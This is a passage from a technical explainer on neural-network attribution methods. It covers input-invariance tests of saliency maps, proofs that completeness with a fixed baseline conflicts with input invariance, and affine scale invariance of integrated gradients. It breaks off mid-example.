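Attribution methods make up the third group. Kindermans and colleagues distinguish them from gradients by their insistence on completeness, which they state in the baseline-free form: the attributions should add up approximately to the output itself. Gradient times input and IG belong here, along with deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), which starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If a neuron with inputs $x$ and weights $w$ has an amount $s$ to pass on, its inputs receive

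$$\frac{w \odot (x - x_0)}{w \cdot x}\, s,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $x_0$ is DTD's version of a baseline, called a root point, and each neuron has its own. With $x_0 = 0$ the rule reduces to a form of LRP. PatternAttribution instead derives $x_0$ from the way the neuron's inputs vary together with its output across the data.

They also tested SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, applies another attribution method to each copy, and averages the results.

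The table shows results for this uniform shift and two harder ones, a checkerboard and a drawing of a cat. A dash means the published heatmaps for that shift do not include the method.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | – | – |
| Guided back-propagation | pass | – | – |
| PatternNet | pass | – | – |
| Gradient times input | fail | fail | fail |
| IG, zero baseline | fail | fail | fail |
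| IG, black baseline | pass | fail | fail |
| DTD, LRP root | fail | fail | fail |
| DTD, PatternAttribution root | pass | pass | pass |
| SmoothGrad | same as the underlying method | – | – |

Under the uniform shift, every failure is in the third group, apart from those that SmoothGrad inherits from it. For gradient times input, the construction gives the size of the failure exactly. Both networks have the same gradient on paired inputs, so

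$$(x + m) \odot \nabla f_2(x + m) = x \odot \nabla f_1(x) + m \odot \nabla f_1(x).$$

The last term is the error that the shift introduces. For a white digit on a black background, black pixels have the value 0 in the first encoding and get an attribution of 0, while each white pixel gets its gradient. In the second encoding, white pixels have the value 0 and get an attribution of 0, while each black pixel gets minus its gradient. The first heatmap shows only the strokes of the digit and the second only the space around them (grey pixels at the edges of the strokes appear in both), so a user would draw opposite conclusions about what the network relies on.

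IG with a zero baseline has the same problem, as in the two-pixel example. The black baseline avoids this because Kindermans and colleagues define it as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which changes from 0 to $-1$ when the data are shifted. LRP fails because its root stays at zero, but PatternAttribution passes because its root depends on covariances, which do not change when a constant is added to the data.

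They say the gradient and the signal methods succeed because these methods depend entirely on the weights or patterns, which the two networks share. They add that the same methods would fail if the networks had different weights, even if the predictions were identical. That can happen with guided back-propagation, whose result depends on where the ReLUs are, but not with the gradient, which satisfies implementation invariance.

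### The checkerboard and the cat

IG with a black baseline had passed, so Kindermans and colleagues looked for a shift that would make it fail. They added a checkerboard image $m$ to every digit and adjusted the biases as before. After this shift, the counterpart of a black image is the checkerboard, which no uniform baseline can match. The checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps for gradient times input, for IG with either baseline, and for DTD with the LRP root. PatternAttribution was the only attribution method whose heatmap did not change.

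The final experiment goes further and chooses the explanation first. Suppose someone wants gradient times input to return the heatmap $\hat{s}$ for a particular image $x$. They can solve for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f_1(x)} - x,$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. The shifted image is then $\hat{s} / \nabla f_1(x)$, and multiplying it by the gradient leaves exactly $\hat{s}$.

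The two-pixel model shows how much freedom this gives. Its gradient is $(2,3)$, and the input is $(1,1)$. To obtain the attribution $(10, 0)$, the formula sets

$$m = \left(\tfrac{10}{2} - 1,\ \tfrac{0}{3} - 1\right) = (4, -1).$$

The input becomes $(5, 0)$, the adjusted model is $2z_1 + 3z_2 - 5$, and its output is still 5. Gradient times input now gives $(10, 0)$, so the first pixel gets twice the output and the second, which has the larger weight, gets nothing. Since neither component of the gradient is zero, a different shift could just as easily have produced any other pair of numbers.

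Kindermans and colleagues chose a hand-drawn cat for $\hat{s}$ and an MNIST digit for $x$. They clipped every entry of the shift to the range from $-0.3$ to $0.3$ because, they explain, the heatmap would otherwise have shown only the cat. The clipping also limits the shift at pixels where the gradient is almost zero and the formula would give an enormous value. The cat was visible in the heatmaps for gradient times input, for IG with a zero or a black baseline, and for DTD with the LRP root, although they had designed the shift for gradient times input alone. PatternAttribution again passed the invariance test.

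They write that all methods except PatternAttribution fail this test, but their figures show only the attribution methods. The gradient, guided back-propagation and PatternNet must also pass both of the harder tests, because the weights and activations are the same in both networks for every $m$.

IG's attribution to the cat can be defended as correct relative to the baseline, because the pattern really is in the shifted input. The checkerboard is a clearer case. An image of zeros in the shifted encoding corresponds to $-m$ in the original one, a checkerboard with its signs reversed. The digit differs from that image by a checkerboard, and a complete attribution has to account for the difference. But the checkerboard is in every input and the biases cancel it, so it can't help the network tell a 3 from an 8. The heatmap therefore misleads someone who reads it to learn why the network chose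 3, even though the attributions have the correct sum.

The manipulation requires control over the preprocessing and the first-layer biases, which a model's supplier often has. Kindermans and colleagues concede that anyone looking at the heatmap would notice a cat on top of a digit. They worry more about language and audio models, where implausible attributions are hard to recognise by looking and people most need attributions to understand the data.

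### How strong the evidence is

Kindermans and colleagues put the heatmaps side by side and judged whether they looked identical, but did not measure how much they differed. Julius Adebayo, who had also worked on the input-invariance experiment, was the first author of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which warned that relying on visual assessment alone can be misleading. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), Zhou, Ma and colleagues note that the 2017 test used only visual analysis, and they use rank correlation to quantify invariance instead.

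This matters less than it might seem for most of the table, because the formulas already determine which methods pass. The gradients are equal by construction, and the error term $m \odot \nabla f_1(x)$ is zero only at pixels where the shift or the gradient is zero. The pictures show that the failure is large enough to see on an ordinary trained network. They don't show how it varies from image to image or how often the highest-ranked pixels change, which would matter to someone who acts on the ranking.

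The small network is not a serious weakness, since the algebra is the same for a network of any size. Kindermans and colleagues also used a larger network, VGG16, on ImageNet photographs, but only to show that changing the reference point changes the heatmaps of IG and DTD. They didn't repeat the shift test on it, so they didn't measure the size of the effect on photographs.

A bigger limitation is that all three tests use the same kind of transformation, adding a constant vector. Suppose we instead change the units, writing pixels from 0 to 255 rather than from 0 to 1, and divide the first-layer weights by 255 to compensate. Every component of the gradient becomes 255 times smaller, so the gradient no longer satisfies the condition $A(x,f_1) = A(z,f_2)$ on paired inputs. Gradient times input does satisfy it, because the pixel value grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. This reverses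 the result of the shift test, where the gradient satisfied the condition and gradient times input did not. One could reply that the gradient still mirrors the model, which has become less sensitive to a change of one unit, but then "mirror" can't mean "stay the same", as it did in the shift test. An experiment that changed the units instead of shifting the input would have favored multiplying by the input.

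Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is good. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image and network would pass, so input invariance can rule out a method but can't establish that its heatmaps explain anything. PatternAttribution, the only attribution method to survive all three shifts, came from a 2017 paper with six of the same eight authors. It failed a different check in *When Explanations Lie*, as did DTD, LRP and guided back-propagation. DeepLIFT was the only method of this kind to pass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that some saliency methods produce results that are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data.

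### Later versions and related tests

Kindermans and colleagues released the paper on 2 November 2017 and presented it that year, with the same definition of input invariance, at a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference. In 2019 it became a chapter of the book *Explainable AI*, with the same title and eight authors. Papers that cite the chapter describe the same central finding as those that cite the 2017 version. For example, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites the chapter for showing that some saliency methods are not invariant to a constant shift that leaves the output unchanged.

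That paper calls the shift test an "input-side analogue" of its own study of how gradients change when a network's parameters change but its function does not. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) lists the failures among the field's documented problems. Both papers cite the 2017 finding as established background.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) measures a related property, the "input independence rate", for a single, unadjusted model. It uses gradient descent to find a connected patch of pixels that can look different from the original region but hardly changes the model's scores for any class. The search starts from the pixels of a dog and stays close to them, so the patch still shows a dog but has almost no effect on the output. Adding the patch should change the attribution by less than a threshold at which people would notice.

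In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tetkova (2023) altered images in ordinary ways that preserve their class, and required the explanation to highlight the same part of the object afterwards. In both cases the picture changes while the model stays fixed, whereas Kindermans and colleagues changed how every picture is represented and adjusted the model to match. The gradient always passes their shift test, but it is not guaranteed to pass either of the other two tests.

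Kindermans and colleagues describe their experiment as a demonstration that at least one transformation causes numerous methods to attribute incorrectly, which is a narrower claim than some later citations might suggest. They still regard saliency methods as valuable tools. As a partial remedy, they suggest normalising the data before computing attributions to cancel the particular shift, which allows many of the failing methods to pass. But this requires knowing which transformation to cancel, and they expect that other transformations would defeat it. They therefore call for research into which methods and reference points would guarantee reliability for all possible transformations.

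## Why completeness with a fixed baseline excludes input invariance

IG with a zero baseline failed all three shifts in the experiment with handwritten digits, although it satisfies all six of the 2017 axioms. A different path from baseline to input would not have helped, because any method that satisfies completeness and uses the same baseline vector $x'$ for every network violates input invariance on every model whose output is not constant. The proof is short, but the similar names can wrongly suggest that the conflict is between input invariance and implementation invariance.

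### Two invariances, neither of which implies the other

For a model $f$ and a shift $m$, let

$$f_m(z) = f(z - m).$$

This is the adjusted model. It undoes the shift and then applies $f$, so $f_m(x + m) = f(x)$. With $A(x, f)$ for the attribution at input $x$, the two axioms are:

- Implementation invariance: if $f(x) = h(x)$ for every $x$, then $A(x, f) = A(x, h)$ for every $x$.
- Input invariance, for shifts: $A(x + m, f_m) = A(x, f)$ for every $x$ and $m$.

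Implementation invariance, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau call model invariance, applies only to networks that compute the same function, and it compares them at the same input. Input invariance compares two networks at different inputs, and these networks usually compute different functions. The original and adjusted two-pixel models give the same output only on paired inputs, so implementation invariance doesn't apply to them.

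*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) lists the two as separate requirements, but it illustrates input invariance with a different property, namely that the highlighted regions should move with an image when someone moves it sideways. The survey then cites the 2017 experiment, which it describes as a translation from $x$ to $x + c$. Adding $c$ changes the brightness of the pixels without moving them. The experiment also adjusts the network, whereas an image moved sideways goes into the same network as before. The survey reports that IG fails but doesn't mention that IG passed the uniform shift with a black baseline.

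IG with a zero baseline has implementation invariance, because it uses only the gradients of the function, and it fails the shift test. Guided back-propagation is the reverse case. It passes the shift test, but two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions from it. The one-ReLU network used earlier to test sensitivity gives an example. It returns the smaller of $x$ and 1, and so does a second network with three ReLUs:

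$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

In the second network, the first two terms add up to $x$, and the third cancels any rise beyond 1. Guided back-propagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on and the signal is positive. At $x = \tfrac12$, the first network's single ReLU is on, but the minus sign in front of it makes the signal negative, so the attribution is 0. In the second network, only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is on and its signal is positive, so the attribution is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found a pair of equivalent networks with this problem in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper on IG. Of the five methods they compared, only IG gave both networks the same attributions.

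The same example shows why guided back-propagation passes the shift test. Subtracting 1 from the input and adjusting the bias turns the first network into $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. At $z = -\tfrac12$ its ReLU is on and the backpropagated signal is negative, so the attribution is 0 again. But shifting the three-ReLU network instead would produce a model with the same predictions, for which guided back-propagation would give 1. The method passes only because Kindermans and colleagues made the smallest possible change to the original network. A method with implementation invariance would give the same result for any network that computes $f_m$.

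All four combinations of the two properties occur among well-known methods:

| | Passes the shift test | Fails the shift test |
|---|---|---|
| Has implementation invariance | Gradient | IG with a zero baseline |
| Lacks implementation invariance | Guided back-propagation | LRP |

### Do gradients depend on the weights?

Kindermans and colleagues would dispute the gradient's place in this table. They remark that the gradient, like guided back-propagation and PatternNet, would fail if the two networks had different weights but made the same prediction for every input. They call this a failure of input invariance, but the claim is about implementation invariance. The example above confirms the claim for guided back-propagation.

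The claim is false for the gradient. Two networks that agree on every input also agree near $x$, and the derivative at $x$ depends only on the values near $x$. Both networks in the example have slope 1 at $x = \tfrac12$, whatever their weights.

A small exception occurs at the kink of a ReLU, where software has to return a slope by convention, and most libraries return 0. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $x$, whose slope is 1 everywhere, but these libraries return 0 at $x = 0$. This happens only at isolated inputs, so it can't support a general claim about networks with different weights.

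The remark is right under a more charitable reading, which takes "every input" to mean every image in the dataset, since Kindermans and colleagues define their paired networks over the samples of a training set. Suppose two pixels have the same value in every image. Then the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ make identical predictions on the dataset, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Sundararajan and colleagues listed this as a limitation of attribution in 2016: if two features often occur together, a model may put weight on either or both, and the attributions vary accordingly. But such models differ on inputs outside the dataset, so they are not functionally equivalent, and implementation invariance does not require their attributions to match.

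### The proof

Now take a method that satisfies completeness and uses one baseline $x'$, often zero in practice, for every network.

The 2016 version of IG almost fixed the baseline at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied an image by a number $\alpha$ that ran from 0 to 1, and collected the gradients at the scaled images. With pixels between 0 and 1, a smaller $\alpha$ makes the image darker, and they thought a network would naturally cope with this because its training set presumably contained some dark photographs. With pixels between $-1$ and 0, a smaller $\alpha$ makes the image lighter, until it is white at $\alpha = 0$.

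Before the shift, completeness gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x, x', f) = f(x) - f(x').$$

After the shift, the input is $x + m$, the model is $f_m$, and the baseline is still $x'$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x + m, x', f_m) = f_m(x + m) - f_m(x') = f(x) - f(x' - m).$$

Input invariance requires each attribution to stay the same, so the two sums must be equal. That means

$$f(x') = f(x' - m).$$

If this holds for every $m$, then $f$ is constant, because $x' - m$ can be any point. So completeness with a fixed baseline and input invariance can hold together only for constant models. The argument needs only the published definitions, but neither of the 2017 papers states it. Kindermans and colleagues showed that particular methods fail input invariance, and left open whether another complete method with the same baseline might satisfy it.

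In the two-pixel model, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the shift is $(-1,-1)$. Before the shift, the attributions of the two white pixels must add up to $5 - 0 = 5$. Afterwards they must add up to $5 - 5 = 0$, because the adjusted model also returns 5 at the baseline. IG gives $(2,3)$ before the shift and $(0,0)$ after it, and no other complete method can give matching attributions either, because the totals differ.

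The total changes by $f(x') - f(x' - m)$, which does not depend on the input, so the change is the same for every image in a dataset. For an image with one white and one black pixel, $x = (1,0)$, the total goes from 2 to $-3$, which is also a fall of 5.

### What the proof covers

The proof doesn't use linearity, either kind of sensitivity, implementation invariance or a path, so it applies to IG, BShap, DeepLIFT with a fixed reference input, and path methods whose paths double back. DeepLIFT can give different attributions for equivalent networks, but completeness still fixes the sum of the attributions.

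The argument relies on allowing every shift. If we allow only uniform shifts, which add the same number to every pixel, the condition is weaker. With a baseline of zero, the model must return the same output for every uniformly grey image. The model $x_1 - x_2$ meets this condition without being constant.

Equal totals don't guarantee equal attributions. For the function $x_1 - x_2$ with a zero baseline, completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity together give the attributions $(x_1, -x_2)$. Adding $c$ to both pixels changes these to $(x_1 + c,\ -x_2 - c)$, which have the same total.

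The same reasoning works for any model that is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_n(x_n)$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and Sensitivity(b) force the attribution $h_j(x_j) - h_j(x_j')$ on a feature that determines the output by itself. With linearity, feature $j$ gets this amount in the sum as well, so a shift with a fixed baseline changes its attribution by

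$$h_j(x_j') - h_j(x_j' - m_j).$$

In the two-pixel model these changes are $-2$ and $-3$, which together make up the loss of 5. When features interact, the proof determines only the total change, and methods may divide it among the features differently.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that a failure will be visible. If a network's scores lie between 0 and 1, the total attribution can change by at most 1, or about 0.001 per pixel when spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. In the uniform shift from the 2017 experiment, the change in the total is the network's score for an all-black image minus its score for an all-white one, and these scores could easily be similar. The proof alone doesn't explain why the heatmaps looked so different. The change at each pixel depends on the method's formula, and large positive and negative changes can cancel in the total.

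For the same reason, checking that the baseline's score is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, is an unreliable safeguard. The check would work in the two-pixel model, where the score at $(0,0)$ rises from 0 to 5. It might fail with the checkerboard shift, because a digit classifier may well give a score near zero to the reversed checkerboard that the zero vector then represents. The attributions would then sum to almost the right total in both encodings, but the checkerboard would still appear in the heatmap.

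### The other axioms without completeness

If completeness is really to blame, the remaining requirements should be compatible without it. One method that satisfies them all is enough to prove this, even if nobody would want to use it. Consider this rule:

$$V_i(x, f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if changing } x_i \text{ alone could change the output from } f(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

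The method satisfies Sensitivity(a). If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and their outputs differ, then changing $x_i$ to $x_i'$ changes the output, so feature $i$ gets 1. It satisfies Sensitivity(b) because a feature that never affects the output gets 0. It is also implementation invariant because it depends only on the function's values.

To check input invariance, we replace feature $i$ of the shifted input $x + m$ with a number $t$. The adjusted model then returns what the original model returns when feature $i$ of $x$ is $t - m_i$. As $t$ runs over all numbers, so does $t - m_i$, so both models produce the same set of outputs. Either both sets contain a value other than $f(x)$ or neither does.

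The two white pixels get $(1,1)$ in both encodings. Their sum is 2, which matches neither of the totals that completeness requires. The attribution is also nearly useless because it gives no sign or size. In an ordinary image classifier, almost every pixel could affect the score if it changed enough, so the heatmap would be nearly uniform. If the model's outputs are bounded, the rule can include sizes by assigning each feature the difference between the highest and lowest outputs that changing it alone could produce. This version satisfies the same four requirements but still gives no sign. Both rules are constructed to test consistency, and neither appears in the two 2017 papers.

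Neither rule is linear. For example, doubling the model leaves every $V_i$ at 0 or 1. This nonlinearity is unavoidable, for a reason unrelated to completeness.

Sensitivity(a) with a fixed baseline seems to apply only to inputs that differ from $x'$ in one feature, but input invariance extends it to every input. Suppose changing feature $i$ of $x$ gives a point $b$ with a different output. Shifting every input by $x' - b$ puts $b$ on the baseline, so Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero attribution for feature $i$ in the shifted encoding. Input invariance then requires the same attribution in the original encoding. So whenever $V_i$ is 1, every method that satisfies both requirements must give feature $i$ a non-zero attribution.

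A linear method can't do that. Take models with one feature, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the attributions of the models $z$ and $z^2$ at some input. Both must be non-zero. By linearity, the model

$$k(z) = a_2 z - a_1 z^2$$

gets $a_2 a_1 - a_1 a_2 = 0$. But $k$ is not constant, so its attribution should be non-zero too. The gradient fails in just this way. At the input 1 the slopes of $z$ and $z^2$ are 1 and 2, and $k(z) = 2z - z^2$ is flat there, although its output rises from 0 to 1 between $z = 0$ and $z = 1$.

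So with a fixed baseline, an input-invariant method can't satisfy both linearity and Sensitivity(a), even without completeness. It can satisfy either one alone, as the gradient does with linearity and $V$ does with Sensitivity(a).

### Dividing the whole output

Requiring attributions to sum to a particular total doesn't by itself conflict with input invariance. In the baseline-free form of completeness that Kindermans and colleagues use, the attributions sum to $f(x)$ before a shift and to $f_m(x + m)$ after it, and these two values are always equal.

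The simplest rule with this total divides the output equally among the features:

$$E_i(x, f) = \frac{f(x)}{n}.$$

The two white pixels get $(2.5, 2.5)$ in both encodings. The rule also satisfies implementation invariance and linearity. But it breaks Sensitivity(b), as every method with a baseline-free total must, because of constant models. For the model $5x_1$ at the input $(1,1)$, equal division gives $(2.5, 2.5)$, so half of the credit goes to a pixel that the model ignores. The rule also breaks Sensitivity(a). When the two-pixel model has the baseline $(1,0)$ and the input $(0,0)$, only the first pixel changes and the output falls from 2 to 0, but that pixel gets $0/2 = 0$.

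Equal division shows that the conflict with input invariance comes from subtracting $f(x')$ while keeping $x'$ fixed. Dropping the subtraction resolves the conflict, but irrelevant features can then receive credit.

### Giving something up

One response is to reject input invariance, choose an encoding by convention and compute every attribution in that encoding. Sarpong and Commey regard choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep, and think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This view works well when the explanations come from different methods, but it helps less here because $(2,3)$ and $(0,0)$ come from the same method with the same axioms and the same setting. A user who prefers completeness to input invariance can't use that preference to decide which of the two to believe.

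Another response is to give up completeness. The gradient then passes every shift test, at the cost of Sensitivity(a) and of attributions that a user can treat as shares of a score. Merely dropping completeness isn't enough, however. One of the rules that Taimeskhanov and Garreau arrive at without it, for two features between 0 and 1, gives the first feature

$$\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy,$$

the average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and the other feature runs over its whole range. The second feature gets the corresponding average. For the two white pixels the result is $(3.5, 4)$. In the shifted encoding the pixels run from $-1$ to 0, and averaging over that range gives $(3.5, 4)$ again. If the software goes on averaging from 0 to 1, it gives $(6.5, 6)$. The range of the average now causes the same trouble as the fixed baseline did.

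The remaining option is to keep completeness and shift the baseline with the input. If $x'$ becomes $x' + m$ when the input becomes $x + m$, then $f_m(x' + m) = f(x')$, and the two totals are equal for every model and every shift.

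## Re-encoding the baseline together with the input

Shifting the baseline along with the input makes the two totals equal, but a method could still divide that total differently in the two encodings. Suppose a method computes gradient times input and rescales the results to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For the two white pixels with a black baseline, it gives $(2,3)$. Now subtract 1 from the first pixel and add 1 to the second. The input becomes $(0,2)$, the baseline becomes $(-1,1)$, and the adjusted model is $2z_1 + 3z_2 - 1$. The total is still 5, but gradient times input is now $(0,6)$, which rescales to $(0,5)$.

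With integrated gradients, every feature keeps its attribution if the user re-encodes the baseline in the same way as the input, whether the re-encoding is a shift, a change of units or both.

### Affine scale invariance

Let $T$ re-encode each feature separately by a scaling and a shift, so that $T_i(x) = c_i x_i + d_i$ with $c_i \neq 0$. As with a plain shift, the adjusted model undoes $T$ and then applies $f$, so it is $f \circ T^{-1}$. Affine scale invariance (ASI) requires

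$$A(x, x', f) = A(Tx,\ Tx',\ f \circ T^{-1})$$

for every such $T$. This covers conversions between units and the common practice of subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Since $c_i$ can be negative, it also covers turning a photograph into its negative.

To prove that IG satisfies ASI, write $z = Tx$, $z' = Tx'$ and $g = f \circ T^{-1}$. The shift $d_i$ cancels in the distance that feature $i$ moves, which leaves

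$$z_i - z_i' = c_i\,(x_i - x_i').$$

Straight lines stay straight, and each point on the new line is the re-encoded version of the corresponding point on the old one:

$$z' + \alpha(z - z') = T\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ in feature $i$ at any of these points is $1/c_i$ times the slope of $f$ at the original point. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z, z', g) = c_i\,(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{1}{c_i}\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', f).$$

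The plain gradient fails ASI because it has the factor $1/c_i$ but no distance to cancel it.

The constant shift that Kindermans and colleagues tested in 2017 is the case where every $c_i$ is 1 and $d$ is the shift $m$. In the two-pixel example, black becomes $(-1,-1)$ in the shifted encoding. IG with that baseline gives $(2 \cdot (0+1),\ 3 \cdot (0+1)) = (2,3)$, the same as before the shift.

Each pixel can have its own $d_i$, so the result also applies to the checkerboard and the cat. If the baseline had been the checkerboard instead of a uniform image, IG would have produced the same heatmap as for the original digit with a black baseline.

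ASI re-encodes a given baseline $x'$ along with the input, so unlike input invariance, it doesn't test the rule for choosing $x'$. IG therefore always satisfies ASI, but it passes an input-invariance test only if the rule picks the re-encoded baseline. A rule that always picks zero does this when only the units change, because $T(0) = 0$ without a shift.

### One temperature on three scales

Suppose a model's only feature is a temperature, and its output is 0 at 0°C and rises by 0.1 per degree Celsius. At 20°C the output is 2. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 and the adjusted model is $(t - 32)/18$. In kelvin, the temperature is 293.15 and the adjusted model's slope is again 0.1.

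| | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 20 | 68 | 293.15 |
| Output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.1 |
| IG, baseline 0 on that scale | 2 | 3.8 | 29.3 |
| IG, baseline 10°C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zero is a different temperature on each scale, and zero kelvin is far colder than any weather. The three attributions in that row are all correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. In the last row, the baseline is the same temperature on every scale (10 °C, 50 °F or 283.15 K), so the attribution is 1 in all three columns.

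ASI requires only that a comparison with a particular temperature not depend on the temperature scale. It doesn't favor 10°C over 0°C as a baseline. If the user picks 0°C and writes it as 32 in Fahrenheit, IG gives 2 on both scales.

### Singling out IG with the axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, include ASI among their axioms because they think a feature's zero point and units should not determine its attribution. Many path methods violate it, including the bent path used earlier to show that symmetry-preservation alone doesn't single out IG. The path's shape depends on how far each feature moves, which changes with the units. For $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, \tfrac12)$, the bent path gave attributions of $(\tfrac25, \tfrac1{10})$. If we measure the second feature in units half as large, the input becomes $(1,1)$ and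 the model becomes $\tfrac12 z_1 z_2$. Both features now move by the same amount, so the path is straight and the attributions become $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* rules out every such path by proving that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry-preservation and ASI. The proof starts with the path from a baseline of all zeros to an input of all ones. Suppose that feature $i$ exceeds feature $j$ between two points on this path, and that both features equal $g_a$ at the first point and $g_b$ at the second. Take a model that returns $x_i x_j$ while this product is between $g_a^2$ and $g_b^2$, and stays constant outside that range. Swapping the two features doesn't change the output, so they should receive equal attributions.

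The output changes only on this stretch. There the slope in feature $i$ is $x_j$, the smaller value, and the slope in feature $j$ is $x_i$, the larger. Feature $i$ therefore gets less than half of the change and feature $j$ more than half, which violates symmetry-preservation. So all features must rise together, which makes the path straight. ASI extends the result to other inputs and baselines, because a suitable $T$ takes every changing feature from 0 to 1, and undoing $T$ keeps the line straight.

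This theorem assumes a single monotone path. Another theorem in the same paper drops that assumption and covers every method that takes a model, an input and a baseline. Its axioms are linearity, completeness, ASI, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. IG is the only method that satisfies all five axioms, at least on the analytic and ReLU models where IG is defined.

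A short calculation shows how the axioms achieve this for polynomials. Take two features, a baseline of zero and the model $x_1^a x_2^b$. A change of units only multiplies this model by a constant. By ASI and linearity, the first feature must therefore get a fixed fraction $p$ of the output, whatever the input. Now consider $(x_1 + x_2)^n$ with $n = a + b$. Completeness and proportionality give the first feature

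$$\frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2}\,(x_1 + x_2)^n = x_1 (x_1 + x_2)^{n-1}.$$

By linearity, this must equal the sum of the first feature's attributions for the separate terms of $(x_1 + x_2)^n$. Comparing the coefficients of $x_1^a x_2^b$ gives

$$\binom{n}{a}\, p = \binom{n-1}{a-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Each feature's share of a product is thus proportional to its exponent, which is how IG divides it. If $a = 0$, the share is 0, so Sensitivity(b) follows from the other axioms here.

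Non-decreasing positivity extends this to smooth models that aren't polynomials. If a polynomial's partial derivatives are all within $\varepsilon$ of the model's, adding $\varepsilon(x_1 + x_2)$ to the difference between the two, in either order, gives a non-decreasing function. By the axiom, the two attributions of feature $i$ then differ by at most $\varepsilon x_i$. The same argument works for a nonzero baseline, because ASI lets us shift it to zero.

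Proportionality is the premise most open to doubt. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate it with investors whose joint return depends only on the total number of dollars, so it seems fair to pay each in proportion to their investment. They concede that the axiom makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models, and that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. For example, adding a patient's age to their blood pressure is not like adding two investors' dollars.

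Sundararajan and Najmi had already claimed that IG is the only method satisfying proportionality, linearity, Sensitivity(b), ASI and symmetry. They also claimed that if demand monotonicity replaces proportionality, BShap is the only method instead. Both lists leave out completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi treat as part of the problem's definition. Without it, a method that doubled every attribution would also qualify. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the argument for IG has the same gap as the 2017 uniqueness claim, so the later theorem adds non-decreasing positivity.

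Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature in the input never lowers its attribution. IG violates it. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives the whole output to the smaller feature. At $(2.9, 3)$ the first feature gets 2.9, but at $(3.1, 3)$ it gets 0. BShap gives it 1.45 and then 1.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi report BShap attributions of 2.5 and $-1.5$ for this function at $(5,1)$, but their own definition gives $\tfrac12$ to each feature.)

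### Scale invariance in cost-sharing

These results, like the 2017 axioms, come from cost-sharing. There the model is a cost function, its features are the quantities that different people demand, and scale invariance means that their shares of the cost don't depend on the units. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, gives the example of a good sold by weight, where it shouldn't matter whether people state their demands in kilos or tons.

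Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, studied methods that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to a person whose demand never affects the cost. They showed that the Aumann–Shapley method is the only one of these that satisfies both scale invariance and average cost pricing. Average cost pricing is the cost-sharing version of proportionality, and Aumann–Shapley is IG with a zero baseline. Those that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity add people's demands in a random order and charge each person the extra cost. If every order is equally likely, this is the Shapley–Shubik method, or BShap with a zero baseline.

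Sundararajan and Najmi turn an attribution problem into a cost-sharing problem using the same steps as the proof about averages of monotone paths. ASI justifies the first step, which shifts the baseline to zero and reverses any feature whose value is lower at the input than at the baseline.

The shift has no counterpart in cost-sharing, where scale invariance covers only changes of units. A demand of zero there means that somebody wants nothing, so there is no reason to move the zero. Features such as brightness or temperature have no such natural zero. The discrepancy between the two encodings of the white pixels came from moving the zero, so the cost-sharing axiom would not have prevented it.

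### When the re-encoding is not linear

Some re-encodings change a feature's scale nonlinearly, such as replacing incomes with their logarithms or describing a square by its side length instead of its area. ASI doesn't cover these re-encodings, and they can change IG's attributions even if the user re-encodes the baseline correctly.

Suppose a model computes the volume of a box with a square base as $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the area of the base and $x_2$ is the height. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Now describe the base by the length of its side, $u$, so that $x_1 = u^2$ and the model becomes $u^2 x_2$. The input is still $(1,1)$ and the baseline is still $(0,0)$, because a square with no area has sides of length zero. IG now gives

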